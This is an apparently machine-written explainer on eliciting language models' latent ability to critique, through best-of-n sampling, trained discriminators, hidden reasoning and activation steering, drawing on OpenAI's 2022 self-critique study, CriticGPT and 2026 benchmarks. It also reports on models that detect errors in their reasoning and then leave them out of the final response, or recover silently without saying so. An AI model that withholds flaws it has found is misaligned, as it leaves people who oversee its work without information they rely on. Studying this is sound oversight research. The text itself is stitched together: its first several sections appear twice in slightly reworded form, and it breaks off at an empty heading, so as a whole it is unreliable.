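# Best-of-n sampling and search as ways to draw out a language model's ability to critique

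## Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without retraining it. The model produces n candidates for the same input, and a scoring rule selects the highest-ranked one. Developers often apply the method to answers, but they can also apply it to critiques. A critique describes a specific flaw in an answer in ordinary language, such as a wrong date in a summary or a missing check in a program. Much of the interest in critiques comes from scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks where they struggle to judge the output themselves. Someone who would never find the bug in a long program may still recognise it once a critique points to the line.

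A model can often detect that an answer is flawed but fail to identify the flaw. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes ten random examples of an OpenAI model's output, one of which shows this problem. The model had to summarize the tension in a short story about a couple who have been in an accident. Its summary described two layers of tension, the reader's uncertainty about the accident and the strain between the man, who wants to smooth the conversation, and the woman, who is still angry. When the researchers had the same model judge this summary, it put the probability of a flaw at 0.879. They then sampled eight critiques from it. A human reader marked two as helpful, one stating that the story has only one layer of tension and the other that nothing in it shows the woman to be angry. The other six failed, including one that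 faulted the summary for not explaining a flat tire, one that attributed the anger to the man, and one that stated only that the answer "misrepresents the text".

If those eight are typical, a single draw would have produced a useless critique three times in four, and a person relying on it would have had little reason to doubt the summary. This could not have been predicted from the score alone. Another of the ten examples, a summary of measures against the coronavirus, had almost the same score (0.878), but the human reader accepted six of its eight critiques.

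*AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the work, states that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". These two possibilities call for different remedies. If a model can't state a flaw, more sampling won't help, and only a better model or better training will. If it can but usually doesn't, drawing more critiques and choosing well among them should bring the explanation out. This second possibility is called latent critique ability, meaning that the model can state the flaw but does not reliably do so in one sample.

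### Scores for answers and scores for critiques

A discriminator is a model, or a mode of the same model, that judges whether an answer is flawed without saying how. In the 2022 experiment one model did both jobs. Its input consisted of a passage, a question about the passage and an answer, followed by a line asking whether there were any critiques. The next token (the next unit of text) was then either Yes or No. Instead of letting the model pick one, Saunders and colleagues took the probabilities that it gave to both and computed

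critiqueability score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]).

Dividing the probability of Yes by the combined probability of Yes and No discards any probability the model gave to other tokens. If Yes gets 0.60 and No gets 0.20, the score is 0.75. A score is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict because it can rank two answers even when the model would call both flawed.

The helpfulness score uses the same formula, but the prompt also contains a critique, and the model judges whether that critique is valid and useful. In the example of the couple, the accepted critique about the woman's anger scored 0.917, but a rejected one, about whether the man really wanted to smooth the conversation, scored nearly as high at 0.886.

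To get a critique, the researchers put the "Yes" into the prompt themselves, so the model critiqued every answer, including those with no flaws. One can use the critiqueability score to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score to decide whether to keep it.

*ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a recent relative of this design for computer code, with the order reversed. Its critic first writes a short critique and then emits a special verdict token, whose probability of pass against fail serves as the score. The paper reports that writing the critique first gives better-calibrated scores than predicting a number directly, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed pass rates more closely. For grading programs this is presumably the better arrangement. For comparing detection with explanation it is less clean, since the score already depends on what the critic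 happened to write. The 2022 score comes before any critique exists. (Saunders and colleagues briefly tried other orderings on one synthetic task and found little difference.)

Best-of-n needs a selector to choose among the candidates. The selector can be the helpfulness score, a human, a checker that tests the claimed flaw, or a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score outputs. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a paper on video captions, describes a compact version. The method generates one caption and several critiques of it, uses a reward model trained specifically on critiques to pick the best critique, and revises the caption once based on it. The paper also tests a variant that revises the caption once per critique and then scores the revised captions. This variant may yield good captions, but because it selects captions rather than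 critiques, a poor critique can survive if its revision happens to come out well.

Papers tend to write N for every count of this sort. Two of these counts are easy to confuse here, so n is the number of critiques drawn per answer, and N is the number of answers from which a discriminator or a critique is used to choose.

### The 2022 experiment

The main task was topic-based summarization. Given a passage and a topic, the model had to write up to a paragraph on what the passage says about that topic. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and other web articles, mostly news. OpenAI's paid labelers wrote more than 6,000 topical questions with summaries for more than 2,000 passages. They chose topics for which a keyword search would not be enough.

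The researchers collected data in rounds. They first had labelers write summaries and trained a model on them. Labelers then rated that model's summaries from 1 to 7 and wrote critiques of them, each limited to one issue. In another round, they judged whether the model's critiques were helpful, usually 8 to 16 per summary. The final training set for this task held about 31,000 judgments of whether a summary had a flaw, 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of helpfulness. Labelers also wrote refinements, which are summaries revised to fix a stated flaw. In one case, the model's summary set a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting is a video game, and the refinement moved the kingdom into Minecraft.

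A summary counted as flawed if a labeler had written at least one critique of it, and as sound otherwise. The discriminator therefore learned to predict whether a labeler would criticize a summary, which is only an indirect measure of whether the summary was flawed.

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all of these tasks together, by supervised learning on the human examples. Much of the argument depends on this joint training. If the critic were a separate model, its failure to explain a flaw might only mean that it was the weaker of the two. Here the same weights write, judge and criticise the summary, so the researchers expected that any information about a mistake the model had in one role would also be in the weights it used for the others. The experiment had to test whether the model could use that information from every prompt.

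They repeated the training on five pre-trained models of different capability. They measured scale by each model's loss after fine-tuning rather than by parameter count, which would have been misleading because the models were pre-trained on different datasets.

Summaries have no answer key, so the study added four synthetic tasks in which a short program can check both the answer and the critique.

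| Task | What the model answers | What a valid critique names |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | True or false values that satisfy a logical formula | A clause that the values fail to satisfy |
| Alphabetize | A list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
| RACE | Several multiple-choice questions about one passage | A wrongly answered question and its right answer |

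For instance, if the model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, the critique should be that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The researchers chose these tasks because checking a critique is easier than doing the task, and they hope human reviewers will be in the same position. They first trained the models on 100,000 solved problems, then on 100,000 judgments of answers, half of which were wrong, and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers. They did not train these models on helpfulness.

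### Three measures and the gap between them

Discrimination yields a probability and critiquing yields a sentence, so the two have no natural common scale. The solution in the 2022 paper is to use both for the same job, choosing between answers, and to see how good the chosen answers are. There are three measures:

- **G (generation).** Draw one answer and assess its quality. Average over questions.
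- **D (discrimination).** Draw N = 2 answers to the same question, compute the critiqueability score of each, keep the answer with the lower score, and assess its quality.
- **C (critiquing).** Draw N = 2 answers to the same question and one critique of each. A human rates how severe each critique is, and an invalid critique counts as the least severe. Keep the answer with the milder critique and assess its quality.

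The CD gap is D minus C, the GD gap is D minus G, and the GC gap is C minus G.

Suppose one of two summaries contains a serious error and the other is sound. The discriminator scores them 0.88 and 0.30 respectively, so D keeps the sound one. For C, the critic gets one attempt at each summary. If its critique of the flawed summary is the remark about the flat tire, the human rejects it, and also rejects the critique of the sound summary. C then has no basis for choosing between the two and may well keep the wrong one, although the model had rated them correctly. C can also fail when the critic convinces the human of a severe but mistaken objection to the sound summary.

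Saunders and colleagues had two reasons not to judge the discriminator by its accuracy. Better models write answers with fewer visible flaws, so accuracy would shift with the mix of good and bad answers. A discriminator could also reach a respectable accuracy by detecting which questions are hard, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. Comparing answers to the same question prevents this.

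The study measures quality in several ways, including a rating from 1 to 7 and the share of answers in which labelers find nothing wrong. The most convenient measure is the win rate, which is how often the kept answer beats an ordinary sample from the same model, with ties counting half. G is then 0.5 by construction, and even a perfect selector can only reach 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.75 for N = 2. This ceiling makes sense if the ordinary sample is one of the N answers, because the selector then keeps that same answer with probability 1/N, which is a tie, and otherwise wins. Where answers are either right or wrong, the win rate is (1 + accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of the generator)/2, so an improvement from 60% to 70% correct gives a win rate of 0.55. Small differences in win rate can therefore correspond to sizeable differences in accuracy.

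### Results with one critique per answer

Choosing by the discriminator and choosing by critiques both improved on an ordinary sample, except where a model could not do the task at all. The comparison between the two came out differently from task to task. On topic-based summarization the CD gap was positive: the model picked better summaries by its critiqueability score than a human picked with the help of its critiques. It was positive on 3-SAT as well. On addition and RACE it was negative, which is possible because C gets a check of each critique against the truth and D gets no such help. (The paper's appendix adds Alphabetize to the negative cases, though the main list of results leaves it out.)

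On summarization, where the CD gap mattered most, it stayed roughly constant from the smallest model to the largest. The models' ability to explain flaws did not catch up with their ability to detect them, but their critiques did improve. Human readers rated the larger models' critiques of their own summaries as more helpful, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. On most of the synthetic tasks the gap may have narrowed with scale, but on RACE the trend went the other way, with critiques already close to the best possible performance.

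I would put more weight on the sign of the summarization gap than on its flatness.

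## Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Best-of-n sampling can improve a language model's output without retraining the model. The model produces n candidates for the same input, a scoring rule ranks them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. Developers often apply the method to answers, but they can also apply it to critiques. A critique describes a specific flaw in an answer in ordinary language, such as a wrong date in a summary or a missing check in a program. Much of the interest in critiques comes from the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems on tasks where they struggle to judge the output themselves. Someone who would never find the bug in a long program may still recognise it once a critique points to the line.

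A model can often tell that an answer is flawed but fail to name the flaw. In one of ten random examples from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI model had to summarize the tension in a short story about a couple and an accident. Its summary described two layers of tension: the reader's uncertainty about the accident, and the strain between the man, who wants to smooth the conversation, and the woman, who is still angry. The same model then put the probability that this summary was flawed at 0.879. The researchers sampled eight critiques from it, and a human reader marked two as helpful. One was that the story has only one layer of tension, and the other was that nothing in the story shows the woman to be angry. The six unhelpful critiques included a request to explain a flat tire, a claim that the man was the angry one,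 and a complaint only that the answer "misrepresents the text".

If those eight critiques are typical, a single draw would have been useless three times in four, and a person relying on it would have had little reason to doubt the summary. This can't be predicted from the score alone. Another of the ten examples, a summary of measures against the coronavirus, had nearly the same score (0.878), but the human reader accepted six of its eight critiques.

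A model that doesn't explain a flaw may be unable to, or may explain it only in rare samples. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the work, allows for both possibilities when it says that models know about some problems they "can't or don't articulate". If the model can't state the flaw, more sampling won't help, and only a better model or better training will. If the model can state the flaw but does not reliably do so in one sample, it has latent critique ability, and drawing more critiques and choosing well among them should bring the explanation out.

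### Scores for answers and scores for critiques

A discriminator is a model, or a mode of the same model, that judges whether an answer is flawed without saying how. In the 2022 experiment one model did both jobs. Its input consisted of a passage, a question about the passage and an answer, followed by a line asking whether there were any critiques. The next token (the next unit of text) was then either Yes or No. Instead of letting the model pick one, Saunders and colleagues took the probabilities that it gave to both and computed

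critiqueability score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]).

Dividing by the combined probability of Yes and No excludes the probability the model gave to other tokens. If Yes gets 0.60 and No gets 0.20, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This score is more useful than a verdict because it can rank two answers even when the model would call both flawed.

The helpfulness score uses the same formula, but the prompt also contains a critique, and the model judges whether that critique is valid and useful. In the example of the couple, the accepted critique about the woman's anger scored 0.917, but a rejected one, about whether the man really wanted to smooth the conversation, scored almost as high, at 0.886.

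To get a critique, the researchers put the "Yes" into the prompt themselves, so the model critiqued every answer, including answers without flaws. A user can use the critiqueability score to decide whether a critique is worth asking for, and the helpfulness score to decide whether to keep it.

*ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a recent relative of this design for computer code, with the order reversed. Its critic first writes a short critique and then emits a special verdict token, whose probability of pass against fail serves as the score. The paper reports that this gives better-calibrated scores than predicting a number directly, meaning that the stated probabilities match the actual pass rates more closely. For grading programs it is presumably the better arrangement. For comparing detection with explanation it is less clean, since the score already depends on what the critic happened to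 write, whereas the 2022 score comes before any critique exists. (Saunders and colleagues briefly tried other orderings on one synthetic task and found little difference.)

Best-of-n needs a selector to choose among the candidates. The selector can be the helpfulness score, a human, a checker that tests the claimed flaw, or a reward model, which has learned from human comparisons to score outputs. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) applies best-of-n to critiques of video captions. Its method generates one caption and several critiques of it, uses a reward model for critiques to pick the best one, and revises the caption once using that critique. The paper also compares a variant that revises the caption once per critique and then scores the revised captions. This variant may yield good captions, but it can select a poor critique if the revision happens to come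 out well.

Saunders and colleagues use N for both the number of answers and the number of critiques. From here on, n is the number of critiques per answer, and N is the number of answers from which a discriminator or a critique is used to choose.

### The 2022 experiment

The main task was topic-based summarization, in which the model summarized what a passage said about a given topic in at most a paragraph. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and other web articles, mostly news. OpenAI's paid labelers wrote more than 6,000 topical questions with summaries, on more than 2,000 passages. The researchers asked them for questions that a keyword search could not answer.

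The researchers collected data in rounds, first training a model on summaries that labelers wrote. Labelers then rated that model's summaries from 1 to 7 and wrote critiques, each about one specific issue. In a further round, they judged whether critiques written by the model were helpful, looking at 8 to 16 per summary. The final training set for this task held about 31,000 judgments of whether a summary had a flaw, 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of helpfulness. Labelers also wrote refinements, which are summaries improved to fix a stated flaw. For example, one of the model's summaries set a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting is a video game, and the refinement moved the kingdom into Minecraft.

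A summary counted as flawed if a labeler had written at least one critique of it, and as sound otherwise. Strictly speaking, the discriminator therefore learned to predict whether a labeler would find something to criticize.

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all of these tasks together, by supervised learning on the human examples. Joint training is important to the argument because a separate critic might fail to explain a flaw only because it was the weaker model. Here the same weights write the summary, judge it and criticise it, so the researchers expected any mistake the model "knows about" in one role to be available to it in the others. The experiment had to test whether the model can get at the information in its weights from every prompt.

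They repeated the training on five pre-trained models of different capability. The models differed in their pre-training data, among other things, so the paper measures scale by each model's loss after fine-tuning rather than by parameter count, which would have been misleading.

Summaries have no answer key, so the study added four synthetic tasks for which a program can check both the answer and the critique.

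| Task | What the model answers | What a valid critique names |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | True or false values that satisfy a logical formula | A clause that the values fail to satisfy |
| Alphabetize | A list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
| RACE | Several multiple-choice questions about one passage | A wrongly answered question and its right answer |

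For instance, if the model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, the correct critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The researchers chose tasks on which checking a critique is easier than doing the task, because oversight by critique depends on this. Training began with 100,000 solved problems, then added 100,000 judgments of answers, with half the answers wrong, and 50,000 critiques of wrong answers. The models had no training on helpfulness.

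### Measuring the gap

Discrimination yields a probability and critiquing yields a sentence, so the two have no natural common scale. The 2022 paper gets around this by using both for the same job, choosing between answers, and then assessing the chosen answers. It defines three quantities:

- G, for generation: draw one answer and assess its quality, averaging over questions.
- D, for discrimination: draw N = 2 answers to the same question, compute the critiqueability score of each, keep the answer with the lower score, and assess its quality.
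- C, for critiquing: draw N = 2 answers to the same question and one critique of each. A human rates how severe each critique is, and an invalid critique counts as the least severe. Keep the answer with the milder critique and assess its quality.

The CD gap is D minus C, the GD gap is D minus G, and the GC gap is C minus G.

Suppose one of two summaries contains a serious error and the other is sound. The discriminator scores them 0.88 and 0.30, and D keeps the sound one. For C, the critic gets one attempt at critiquing each summary. If its critique of the flawed summary is something like the remark about the flat tire, the human rejects it, along with the critique of the sound summary. C then has no basis for choosing between the two and may well keep the flawed one, even though the model had rated them correctly. C can also choose wrongly if the human accepts a severe but mistaken objection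 to the sound summary.

Saunders and colleagues had two reasons not to simply measure how often the discriminator is right. First, labelers find fewer flaws in better models' answers, so accuracy would shift with the mix of good and bad answers. Second, a discriminator could be fairly accurate by detecting which questions are hard, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. Comparing answers to the same question prevents this.

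The study measures quality in several ways, including a rating from 1 to 7 and the share of answers in which labelers find nothing wrong. The most convenient measure is the win rate, which is how often the kept answer beats an ordinary sample from the same model, with ties counting half. G is then 0.5 by construction, and even a perfect selector can only reach 1 − 1/(2N), or 0.75 for N = 2. This limit makes sense if the ordinary sample is one of the N answers, because the selector then keeps that sample with probability 1/N, which counts as a tie, and otherwise wins. Where answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate is (1 + accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of the generator)/2. This halves differences in accuracy, so an improvement from 60% to 70% correct gives a win rate of 0.55.

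### Results with one critique per answer

Choosing by the discriminator and choosing by critiques both improved on an ordinary sample, except where a model could not do the task at all. The comparison between them varied by task. On topic-based summarization the CD gap was positive: the critiqueability score picked better summaries than human ratings of the model's critiques did. It was positive on 3-SAT as well. On addition and RACE it was negative, which is possible because C gets a check of each critique against the truth and D gets no such help. (The paper's appendix adds Alphabetize to the negative cases, though the main list of results leaves it out.)

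Scale did not clearly narrow the CD gap on summarization, which stayed roughly constant across the five models. Human readers did rate the larger models' critiques of their own summaries as more helpful, even though those summaries were harder to criticise, but the models' ability to explain flaws did not catch up with their ability to detect them. On most of the synthetic tasks, the gap may have narrowed with scale. RACE showed the opposite trend, with critiques already close to the best possible performance.

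The reliability of the summarization result depends on the labelers, who supplied the ground truth and missed many flaws. Working alone, they found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries, compared with 78% when they were shown eight model-written critiques. Saunders and colleagues call this a large caveat, mainly because the misses may be systematic. They also suggest that the discriminator may sometimes give a summary a high score because its style matches that of a labeler whose summaries tend to draw criticism. Such a score would not reflect any particular flaw, so writing more critiques would not help the model state one.

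The task was also easy for people, who took about ten minutes. In *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a commentary on the Alignment Forum, a former colleague of the team wrote that the work was probably the best published example of its kind but did not convincingly show that the approach would work in practice.

All of these gaps were measured with one critique per answer. On the synthetic tasks, that critique was generated at temperature 0, which removes randomness by always choosing the most probable next token. A positive gap measured this way could equally come from a model that cannot explain the flaw or from one that explains it one time in four.

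### CriticGPT

Two years later OpenAI moved to a more practical task, critiquing computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a code critic from the GPT-4 family. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT was meant to help human trainers spot mistakes in ChatGPT's responses during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more like the ones people prefer.

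To make most of the training data, contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written, mainly in Python, to insert subtle bugs, a step the paper calls tampering. For each bug they wrote an explanation, as if they had caught it in code review. The researchers asked them to verify that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three samples, but did not enforce this strictly. A bug could meet this requirement even if the critic named it in the other two samples, so the data can include flaws that the critic explains only some of the time, as well as flaws that it never explains.

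The contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three from models and one built from the contractor's own description of the bug. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. The finished system usually also searches over critiques as it writes them, so the paper's figures for CriticGPT include the effect of that search unless they are labeled "RL only".

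Contractors who compared critiques of code without planted bugs often disagreed with one another. They can struggle to verify an obscure claim or notice what a critique leaves out, and much of the code has no serious flaw. Planting a bug gives them something to check the critiques against. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without the tampered code, the results were much worse in automated evaluations that used GPT-4 in place of human raters.

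Knowing the bug also allows a new measure, critique-bug inclusion, which is whether a critique catches a particular bug specified in advance. Contractors rate it from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included), and they agree on it more than on any other question about a critique, such as whether it nitpicks. For studying latent ability, this improves on the severity ratings of 2022 because a critique doesn't score higher for pointing out a different problem. However, the measure favors longer critiques, since a critique that makes more claims is more likely to catch the bug.

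The two studies use the word "critique" differently. In the 2022 study, a critique is a single objection, while a CriticGPT critique is a review with several comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the code. One sample from CriticGPT therefore already contains several attempts at naming the flaw.

The evaluation used both inserted bugs and naturally occurring ones, which ChatGPT had produced unprompted and a human rater had already caught. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find, while the naturally occurring ones are closer to what a reviewer would see in practice. On the naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example.

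Both experiments are too dated to be evidence about current models, though their definitions and designs remain much more useful than their numerical results. The 2022 models learned only by imitating labelers. CriticGPT reviewed short snippets without access to other files, a setup its makers did not consider representative of future coding agents.

At least one form of detection without explanation persists in newer models. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the chain, the models sometimes still reached the correct final answer without mentioning the mistakes. The researchers also found a direction in the models' activations that represents this behaviour, and strengthening or weakening it let them control how well the models detected errors.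 This is good evidence that a model can detect a mistake without mentioning it. But the model might still identify the mistake if a user asked, so recovering silently from an error is not the same as failing to explain it on request.

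## Establishing what the model can detect

The CD gap is a difference between two measurements, so an error in either one distorts it. D is meant to measure the flaws the model can detect. If D misses some of them, critiques will appear to close the gap while some of the model's knowledge stays unused. If D includes correct guesses that are not based on any particular flaw, the gap will stay open however many critiques the model writes.

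A trained discriminator is the usual reference for what the model can detect, but it can overestimate or underestimate this. More recently, researchers have looked at the reasoning some models write before they answer and at the models' internal activations.

### Trained discriminators

An appendix to the CriticGPT paper gives the best evidence that a discriminator can miss what a critic finds. McAleese and colleagues wanted to know how much of the model's knowledge their critiques had brought out, so they trained language models as classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. For each program, the classifier output the log-probability that the code was good. Training minimised the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This loss is much higher for confident mistakes. A classifier that gives a tampered program a 50% chance of being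 good has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it a 99% chance has a loss of 4.6.

The researchers put real effort into these classifiers. They added a large amount of good and bad code from other sources and tuned the mix for performance on a validation set. Small models still struggled with the task, and performance improved smoothly with scale. (This was also reassuring about the data. If small models had succeeded, the contractors' edits would probably have contained some trivial giveaway.)

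The classifiers' scores did not predict the critics' performance especially well. McAleese and colleagues found that in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. If the classifier had captured everything the model could detect, the critics should have had little success on these programs. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to reveal what the model can detect, and they left the gap to future work.

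That conclusion seems right, but the 54% doesn't estimate the gap, because the researchers selected cases where the classifier had failed. Measuring how much detected knowledge goes unexplained would require counting the bugs that the classifier detects and the critics miss, and the paper gives no figure for those. Some of the catches may also be lucky, since a CriticGPT review makes several comments, although a comment counts only if it describes the specific bug. Finally, the classifier and the critic were trained separately, so they may disagree partly because they learned different things. The 2022 models learned both tasks with the same weights.

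Averages can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose that, of 100 flawed programs, a discriminator detects 70 and a critic names the bug in 60. The totals differ by only 10, but if the discriminator passed 15 of the critic's 60 programs as sound, the two overlap on just 45. The critic then fails to explain 25 of the 70 flaws that the discriminator detected, and the two together find 85.

Saunders and colleagues had already given three reasons why a critic might beat a discriminator. Writing a critique can work like a chain of thought, where putting the objection into words helps the model judge the answer. A critic can also use more computation, for instance to search over many critiques. Finally, the human labels that train the discriminator may be wrong. The researchers give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet. Labelers would mark the vulnerable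 code as sound, and the discriminator would learn to do the same. A critic might still point to the vulnerability, because a human could verify it after reading the explanation.

A discriminator can also score well without having found a flaw. For example, Saunders and colleagues suspected that the 2022 discriminator used the labeler's writing style. Because the model imitates its labelers, one of its samples might resemble a careful writer's work and the next a careless writer's, so style could even help the discriminator choose between two answers to the same question. The synthetic tasks had no such cue, which is partly why the researchers expected the gap to be harder to close on realistic tasks.

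A critiqueability score can be equally high whether the model is guessing from style or detecting a real flaw that is hard to put into words. Saunders and colleagues compare the second case to telling cats from dogs, which people do at a glance even though they struggle to explain why a photo of a cat doesn't show a dog. A model might likewise reach a correct judgement on statistical grounds that it can't justify. The difference matters for oversight because the human loses nothing when a critic leaves out a guess about style, but never learns of a real flaw that the critic can't state.

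Tampered code reduces the problem of style because the original and tampered programs share nearly all of their text. A large model could still learn what contractors' edits tend to look like. Researchers can check for this by testing the discriminator on edits by contractors whose work was not in its training data.

### Hidden reasoning

Users often don't read the reasoning before a model's final response. If the model names a flaw there, it has evidently found the flaw, whatever the response contains.

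*MMPCBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured how many such findings never reach the user. The benchmark has 3,146 defective questions, most of them with images, in nine subjects from mathematics to medicine. One question asks for an anatomical structure at the base of the skull, but the attached image is a geometric diagram. Others contradict themselves, leave out necessary information or ask for something that nobody could know. Language models made most of the defects by rewriting existing questions or editing their images. Models and graduate students then filtered about 12,000 candidates down to the final set. The models under test got no hint that anything might be wrong.

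The results measure how often a model reports the flaws it finds. They don't measure a CD gap, because the flaws are in the user's question and not in an answer.

A detection counted only if the text explicitly pointed out the problem, so a silent correction counted as a miss. Three language models judged this by majority vote, and their verdicts matched those of human annotators in 88% of a sample of 180. Li and colleagues judged five models' reasoning and responses separately, then computed a drop rate, the share of errors identified in the reasoning but not in the response.

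| Model | Errors identified in the reasoning | Errors identified in the response | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | 51% | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 32% | 37% |
| GLM-4.6V | 42% | 16% | 63% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 44% | 15% | 68% |
| Average | 47% | 28% | 46% |

On average, 46% of the errors that the models identified in their reasoning were missing from the final response. The models differed much less in the number of errors they identified in their reasoning than in the number they included in their responses. Claude's responses identified more than twice as many errors as Doubao's, but most of that difference is in what the two models report rather than what they detect. When a model did include an objection in its response, the quality of the diagnosis fell by an average of only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to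 2.

In these cases, the model finds the problem but does not report it. Its reasoning already contains the explanation, so reading that reasoning would be enough, without sampling more critiques. Asking the model directly whether the question has a problem might also work. Li and colleagues suggest that models suppress their findings in order to comply with the request, which is plausible, but their measurements establish only the omission. More reasoning effort seems to help somewhat. In a small test on 120 defective inputs, raising Claude's effort setting from low to high reduced its drop rate from 27% to 19%, while a larger token budget made no consistent difference.

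Hidden reasoning can overstate what a model has detected when it is used as a reference. A model may raise suspicions in its reasoning and then discard them, and a passing doubt can look like a detection if the question happens to be defective. To check for this, one could count how often the reasoning raises doubts about sound questions. Li and colleagues ran seven models on 639 sound questions and found false alarms on about 1% to 22% of them, but they don't report a separate rate for the reasoning. Some of the 46% could therefore be doubts that these models raise about many questions and usually drop for good reason.

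The reasoning can also be incomplete. Claude's reasoning identified an error in 51% of the inputs, and 72% of those findings also appeared in the response, which accounts for about 37% of the inputs. The responses identified an error in 40%, so in about 3% of the inputs the response pointed out an error that the reasoning had not. That figure only covers errors the model mentioned, and a model might also respond to an error without stating it in either the reasoning or the response.

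### Activations

The silent recoveries in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* may be examples of this. The researchers studied four open models: three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B. For each mathematics problem, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution with one deliberate arithmetic error. The researchers inserted this text at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue.

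In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter model continued from that number and concluded in its reasoning that Janet makes $20. In its final answer, it added three and four correctly and gave $18, without mentioning the change.

The DeepSeek models recovered silently in this way on 55% to 77% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and openly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 43% of cases and recovered silently in 20%.

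A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model detected the error, however. It might have memorised the answer, or ignored its reasoning and solved the problem again. To control for memorisation, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names and numbers, and the DeepSeek models still recovered silently in 69% to 72% of cases. To test the other explanation, they removed the question and left only the faulty reasoning. Silent recovery fell but remained common, at 41% to 67% for the DeepSeek models on GSM8K. This control is less convincing, because the faulty reasoning can repeat the numbers from the question. In the published example, the reasoning still includes the three eggs for breakfast and the four for muffins, so the model could have added them again without noticing that the first sum was wrong.

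The models also recovered much less often from their own mistakes than from inserted ones. On unaltered GSM8K problems, a correct answer followed wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of all runs. Counting only the runs with wrong reasoning, which is the more useful comparison, the rate works out to about 5% to 11%. A model that would hardly ever write 3 + 4 = 6 itself may correct that error unusually easily. Inserted errors may therefore overstate how well a model can detect errors in its own work.

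To look for a trace of detection in the activations, the researchers compared two runs on the same question. In one, the model reasoned correctly without interference. In the other, it recovered from an inserted error. They averaged the activations over the text of the final answer in each run, and defined the critique vector at a given layer as

v = mean over questions of (h_recovered − h_undisturbed),

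where h is the averaged activation. A simple linear classifier, called a probe, could tell the two kinds of run apart almost perfectly.

Only one of the two sets of runs contains errors, so the probe might be detecting the error rather than the recovery. The researchers therefore applied it to runs where the model had failed to recover from an inserted error. It classified 64% to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with at least 98.6% of the true recoveries. The researchers find the lower figure reassuring because it is near the 50% expected of a random classifier. But a probe that detected only recovery should have labeled hardly any of the failed runs as recoveries, so this one seems to be partly detecting faulty reasoning.

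A second probe, trained to separate successful from failed recoveries, did better. Its AUROC on GSM8K, the probability that it ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, was between 0.89 and 0.99, where chance is 0.5. The presence of an inserted error alone can't explain this result. But both probes read activations from the final answer, when the model is already writing the right or wrong sum, so they may be picking up the correction rather than an earlier detection of the error.

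The steering tests are better evidence. Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer while the model works. In these tests, the model reads a worked solution and must name the wrong step or say there is none. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the errors, adding the vector raised accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and subtracting it lowered it by 1.5 to 4.2. On BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers other kinds of logical reasoning, the gains were 1.3 to 7.3 points and the losses 1.7 to 5.1. Steering with the embedding of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

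These effects are modest but informative, because steering adds the same vector for every problem, so the vector can't contain the location of any particular error. If steering leads the model to name the right step, the model must have located the error itself. In one example, a solution contained the sum 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. The unsteered model checked the sum and approved it, while the steered model found that the total should be 29. This looks like latent critique ability in the sense used here, though steering may also make a model quicker to object. Qwen3-4B, for instance, became somewhat worse at recognising correct solutions.

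Steering requires access to the model's weights, which rules it out for most outside researchers studying commercial models. A probe alone is weaker evidence than steering. It can show that a separate classifier can extract information from the activations, but the model may never use that information or be able to state it.

### Choosing a reference and combining two

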